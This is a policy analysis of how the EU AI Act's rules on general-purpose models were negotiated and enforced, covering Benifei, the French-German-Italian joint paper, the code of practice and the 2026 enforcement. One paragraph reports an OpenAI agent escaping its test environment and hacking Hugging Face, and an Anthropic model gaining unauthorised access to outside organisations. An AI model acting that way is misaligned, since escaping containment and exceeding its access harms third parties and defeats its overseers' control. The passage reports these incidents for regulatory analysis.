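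This was not far from a model card. For smaller models, the main remaining difference was whether the duty to disclose would be in the law, with penalties from the start. On the most powerful models, the two sides disagreed as much as before. At the meeting of 27 November, the Spanish presidency said it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct for any model. So by the end of November, Benifei had made most of the concessions he could without also giving up binding rules for the most powerful models.

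### What Rome wanted from the Act

Italy's government had always favoured common European rules on AI, according to a January 2024 dossier by the research services of the Senato della Repubblica and Camera dei deputati. It wanted the Act to protect fundamental rights, set duties and sanctions in proportion to risk, and let Europe keep pace with the United States and China. It asked for clear definitions, including one of foundation models, and for coordination with banking and insurance law. It wanted companies to be able to assess their own systems using guidelines or a collection of examples. It also wanted duties spread along the value chain without overburdening small and medium-sized businesses.

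The Italian government was close to Parliament on some points. It was open to the assessments MEPs wanted of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and it asked for strict rules on software that helps judges research and interpret facts and law.

Italy wanted sanctions in proportion to risk, yet it signed a joint paper that proposed no sanctions at first. The two positions are consistent only if foundation models themselves carry little risk, as the three governments maintained. The aim of protecting small businesses is harder to reconcile with the paper, because few Italian companies train foundation models and many more will buy products built on them. The dossier lists these positions without commenting on the tension. According to its summary of the joint paper, companies would develop foundation models "simply" by self-certifying their characteristics and following best practice.

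### The appeals to the Italian government

On 26 November, eight days after the joint paper, Italian AI researchers published the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, an open letter asking for binding rules. Nine associations and institutions signed it, including the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, along with more than a hundred individuals. Most of the individuals were academics at Italian universities and research institutes, but Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the world's best-known AI researchers, also signed. Several of the Italians held posts in FAIR, a research partnership financed by Italy's national recovery plan, which made it hard for the government to dismiss them as hostile to AI or to its industrial policy.

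Their main argument was economic and resembled Bareis's: without rules for developers, most of them large companies from outside Europe, small European businesses would have to answer for models they did not control. The signatories wrote that model cards and voluntary codes were not enough because nobody could punish a breach. They said experience had amply shown this but gave no examples. Although the government had just signed a paper against such rules, they ended by asking it to "continue" working for clear rules on generative models.

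A group of non-profit organisations, including Don't Spy EU, had written separately to Italian ministers, members of the national parliament and Italy's representatives in Brussels. They asked why Italy would side with two countries that were protecting their own technology companies when it had many open-source software businesses of its own to protect. Italy had no developer with the political weight of Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The Rome communiqué of 30 October suggests one answer, which is that Urso wanted industrial cooperation with Paris and Berlin, and a common line on the Act was part of it.

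In March 2024, Benifei told Baccini that the rules also protect companies that build on foundation models and need certainty about their safety. He did not use this argument about small businesses in his interview with ANSA, though it might have persuaded the Italian government more than a point about OpenAI's board.

### Party rivalry or Parliament's mandate?

Benifei's comments about Italy in November 2023 were narrower than his later remarks. He told ANSA that the Italian, French and German proposal contained "no incentive to respect self-imposed rules". He was criticizing the document, and he directed the criticism at all three governments without singling out Giorgia Meloni's.

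His sharper remarks date from 2024, after the negotiations had ended. On 15 March he told Baccini that Italy was "one of the governments that resisted the most" on the AI Act. Baccini had asked about biometric surveillance, which the Italian government wanted to use in public places, and Benifei had just said that Matteo Piantedosi, the interior minister, would have to stop experiments with such technology. Asked about foundation models earlier in the interview, he criticised Mistral and did not mention Italy. His remark about Italy is therefore weak evidence of what the Italian government did about foundation models, where France and Germany appear to have moved first.

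In an interview with the consultancy Publyon that spring, he complained that the Italian government had produced "only promises" on AI for the past year or so. It had promised tax incentives, partnerships with business and national rules to complement the Act. He said he could support the tax incentives if the government introduced them. The interview did not cover foundation models.

Benifei had political reasons to attack Meloni's government, since his party was in opposition and European elections were approaching. This may explain why he brought up Piantedosi and the broken promises, but not his position on foundation models. Parliament had voted for binding rules by a large majority, and as rapporteur he had to defend them whoever governed Italy. He also opposed the German government, whose chancellor, Olaf Scholz, was a Social Democrat from the same European political family. Party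 loyalty would have given him good reason to go easier on the joint paper, as it would have for his co-rapporteur Tudorache, whose liberal group in Parliament included Macron's party.

In *La costruzione dell'AI Act*, his account of the negotiations, Benifei (2025) does not name Italy or any other government in the dispute over general-purpose models. He writes that the Council feared duties on these models would penalise European developers, while Parliament wanted the law to recognise the models' systemic role and impose proportionate duties along the value chain.

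## What the final law took from each side, and how the dispute returned

Negotiators reached a deal in principle on foundation models in the first 22 hours of the December 2023 trilogue. Baccini reported that the deal started from transparency duties. Police use of AI took two more days to settle, and Parliament's team was under pressure to accept almost all of the governments' position. The two sides resumed talks on 8 December and reached agreement on the 9th. The final law allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or pursuing one of 16 kinds of serious crime, and they normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority.

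Both sides compromised on foundation models. The governments accepted binding rules for the models, which France, Germany and Italy had rejected in their joint paper, and Parliament agreed that most developers would have no duty to reduce risks.

### What the Act requires of developers

The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI models". Every company that offers one in the EU must document it for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

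Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. Meyer (2025) explains in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that developers of these models must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks they find and inform the AI Office of the results. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations). According to the dossier by the Senato della Repubblica and Camera dei deputati, the Commission defended this threshold by saying that it matched the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well enough.

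But the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users or a model's access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). This partly matches Stanford CRFM's proposal to judge models by their demonstrated impact. The arrangement also settled the October 2023 dispute over who would set the criteria. The threshold is in the Act, as MEPs wanted, but the Commission can update it by a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

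Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of the duties unless their model carries systemic risk. Article 28b had contained no such exemption, so this was a gain for small European developers that publish their models.

The Commission may fine breaches up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For Mistral in 2023, that would have been a seventh of the €105 million it had raised in its first weeks. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to fine a start-up that much.

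### A developer that leaves out its safety tests

Under the joint paper, a developer that released a very powerful model without saying how it performed in safety tests might not have broken any rule, because developers' own best practice would have decided whether a model card had to include test results. If test results were required, another company could have reported the omission, and the governance body would have been expected to publish its suspicion of a violation. The developer could then have resolved the matter by adding a paragraph to the card. It would not have been fined unless governments had later created sanctions.

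Under the Act, a model above the threshold must undergo these tests, and its developer owes the AI Office the results. The Commission can then proceed as follows, under the powers that WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists and the penalties in the European Commission's *Article 101*:

1. It asks for the missing documents. A developer that refuses, or sends incomplete or misleading ones, can receive a fine for that alone.
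2. It demands access to the model and evaluates it. Refusing access is also punishable.
3. It requires the developer to correct the problem or reduce the risk.
4. It sends the developer its preliminary findings and hears its defence.
5. It imposes a fine if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

The Commission can punish the original omission without going through the first three steps, and a late correction does not undo the breach. But the Act uses the word "may", so a cautious Commission could stop at any point.

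The Act compares less favorably with the joint paper when a model is below the threshold. The developer has no duty to run adversarial tests, so there may be no results to disclose. The joint paper's model card might at least have mentioned red-teaming. It might also have given the public more information, because the documentation the Act requires goes mostly to authorities and business customers.

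The three governments had wanted no sanctions at first, and the Act gave developers a year without them, though with an end date set in advance. The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

### Where Mistral stood

Mistral's models were below the threshold in December 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that GPT-4 was then the only model above it, and the Italian dossier adds only Gemini. Mistral, which had warned that the Act could "kill" it, therefore initially faced only the lighter duties.

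Mistral's position today is less clear. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names it among the companies that signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, but developers below the computing-power threshold can sign too, so this does not show that any Mistral model has crossed it. The threshold has not changed while developers have used more and more computing power, so a company that wants to keep up with the leaders has to expect to cross it, as Cédric O complained.

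### Did the lobbying work?

Benifei told Baccini in March 2024 that the pressure "had no effect" because the text was "crystal clear" about the AI Office's role and the safety principles for the most powerful models. He added that these principles included environmental impact, which had met much opposition. The same month, Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the lobbying had undermined the Act, because most of Parliament's binding duties had disappeared and only transparency rules remained for models below the threshold.

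| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce risks | All foundation models | None | Models with systemic risk |
| Test the model | All, with independent experts | Results might appear on the model card | Models with systemic risk |
| Inform companies that build on it | All | Model card for all | All, with an exemption for open source |
| Summarise training material | Generative models, copyrighted works only | None | All |
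| Energy | Limit consumption | None | Disclose consumption |

Benifei's claim is wrong if the final law is compared with Parliament's June text. The law kept the duty to reduce risks for only a handful of models, and it replaced the duty to limit energy use with a duty to disclose it. But the law is still stricter than what the joint paper proposed, so Corporate Europe Observatory's account is too pessimistic. The governments and Mistral had wanted no binding rules for models of any size, and they did not get that.

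The final law is closest to the Spanish presidency's draft of 5 November 2023, which already had two tiers with broadly similar duties. The joint paper came two weeks later and seems to have changed little. If lobbying did weaken the Act, it probably did so earlier, between June and October, when MEPs gave up on equal duties for all models. Executives were already campaigning against those duties in June. But governments had preferred softer rules since 2022, before Mistral existed, so Parliament would have had to concede something to them even without lobbying.

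Arthur Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable" for Mistral, and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha praised "significant improvements on the finish line". Mensch's remark is weak evidence of influence, since a company below the threshold would have found most versions of the tiered approach manageable. Andrulis's remark is better evidence that the text improved, from his point of view, late in the negotiations, though he did not say who was responsible.

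In his 2025 article for *BioLaw Journal*, Benifei no longer claims that lobbying had no effect, and he does not mention Mistral. He calls the graduated duties a compromise with the Council, which is more accurate than his 2024 verdict. But he also writes that Parliament introduced transparency duties and then added stricter ones for systemic models, which makes the tiers sound like Parliament's own design when they were a retreat from Article 28b. He is more open about another concession, that Parliament wanted a strong European authority but got an AI Office inside the Commission, which he describes as a first step.

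### The code of practice

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. The AI Office organised a code of practice to fill in the details. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with contributions from more than a thousand companies, academics and other interested parties. The drafting gave developers another chance to influence the rules, and the 2023 argument resumed over what the code should make compulsory.

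According to Meyer, the first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk that developers had to assess. The second referred instead to large-scale manipulation that threatened democratic values, and both also listed large-scale discrimination as a risk. The third draft, of March 2025, moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights to a list "for potential consideration", so developers could choose whether to test for them.

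On 25 March, current and former lawmakers who had worked on the Act protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Benifei was the first signatory. They wrote that "this was never the intention" of the trilogue agreement and called narrowing a law through a code "dangerous" and "undemocratic". According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

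Their legal argument was good. The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and a code that helps developers comply with the Act cannot cancel part of it. Marietje Schaake, one of the experts drafting the code and a former MEP, welcomed the letter's suggestions on the law's scope. A developer might have replied that it is much easier to test whether a model helps with a cyberattack than whether it endangers democracy, but that is a reason to accept less precise results and hardly a reason to make the assessment optional.

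Benifei partly blamed American pressure. He told Meyer it would be "very naive" to think that concessions could satisfy the Trump administration. But after meeting the AI Office's experts, he expected improvements.

The final code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models and one on safety for the most powerful. This time Benifei did say that lobbying had worked, describing the text as "not perfect because pressure from large developers has been felt" in ANSA's *Amid controversy and pressure, EU code on AI models arrives* (2025). He also called for strict application, with checks and sanctions. The Commission later described the duties for the most advanced models as covering harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so the lawmakers appear to have prevailed at least on the meaning of the Act.

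Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has the same legal duties under the Act as one that signs and must show in some other way that it meets them. This voluntary code looks like the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but under their proposal, the code would have been the only source of a developer's promises on safety. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories that did not fully comply right away as acting in good faith.

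Part of the 2023 proposal still survived. Developers helped shape the code that describes a proper risk assessment, and most of them will follow it more closely than the Act. Benifei therefore fought over the code as if it were a law, even though it is voluntary.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

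The Office also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report its developer. Unlike the governance body in the joint paper, it keeps these reports confidential. It can do so because it has other ways to put pressure on developers.

The first serious test came that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the providers should "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

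Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. This episode supports Benifei's 2023 argument better than the crisis at OpenAI did, because voluntary disclosure gave the regulator less than it needed and the regulator had a legal way to ask for the rest.

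The Commission may not be able to do much with the answers. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers doubt that its binding rules apply. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, and that formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December 2026, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

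### What the 2026 amendments left alone

While the AI Office prepared to enforce the rules for models, Parliament and the Council negotiated changes to other parts of the Act. The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

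For general-purpose models, the amendments kept both the fines and the date on which enforcement began. The Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 shows no change to the article on fines. The outcome reversed the priorities of the Commission's 2021 plan. By August 2026 the Commission was enforcing rules on models, which that plan had left out, while the rules for exam-scoring software would not apply for another sixteen months.

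The main dispute was over whether products such as machinery and medical devices should follow only the safety laws of their own sectors. Talks on this collapsed on 28 April after 12 hours. Parliament now wanted looser rules, while the Council hesitated, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026).

Germany again argued for lighter rules. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called EU law a "corset" on industrial AI, and his government backed the centre-right MEPs who wanted the exemption, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. His coalition partners, the Social Democrats, had held the chancellorship when Germany backed the joint paper, but they urged MEPs to resist. They warned that the changes would help foreign companies more than European ones. Several other governments opposed the exemption. Neither account gives France's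 or Italy's position, and neither contains any sign that the three revived their alliance or that any of them tried to reopen the rules for models.

### Benifei's call for liability rules

By October 2026 Benifei had turned to the question of who compensates victims when a model causes harm, which neither the joint paper nor Article 28b had answered. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with this but withdrew it. In 2025 Benifei and Axel Voss asked the Commission to revive it in an updated form, as Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports.

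The hacking incidents strengthened the request. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) presents Benifei's case as one about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the value chain. In the same programme, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, says that Benifei, Voss and other MEPs think people and European businesses are not fully protected when large companies run experiments that can cause harm.

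A fine punishes a developer but does not compensate anyone for the damage. If a flaw in a model makes exam-scoring software mark pupils unfairly, the software company can use the Act to obtain documentation, and the Commission may fine the model's developer. The company must still bear its losses or sue under national law, where it may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model it did not build. Liability rules could make this easier to prove, and they could cover damage during testing even if the Act does not. They would also raise costs for developers, including European ones, so Benifei can expect to hear again the arguments Mistral made in 2023.
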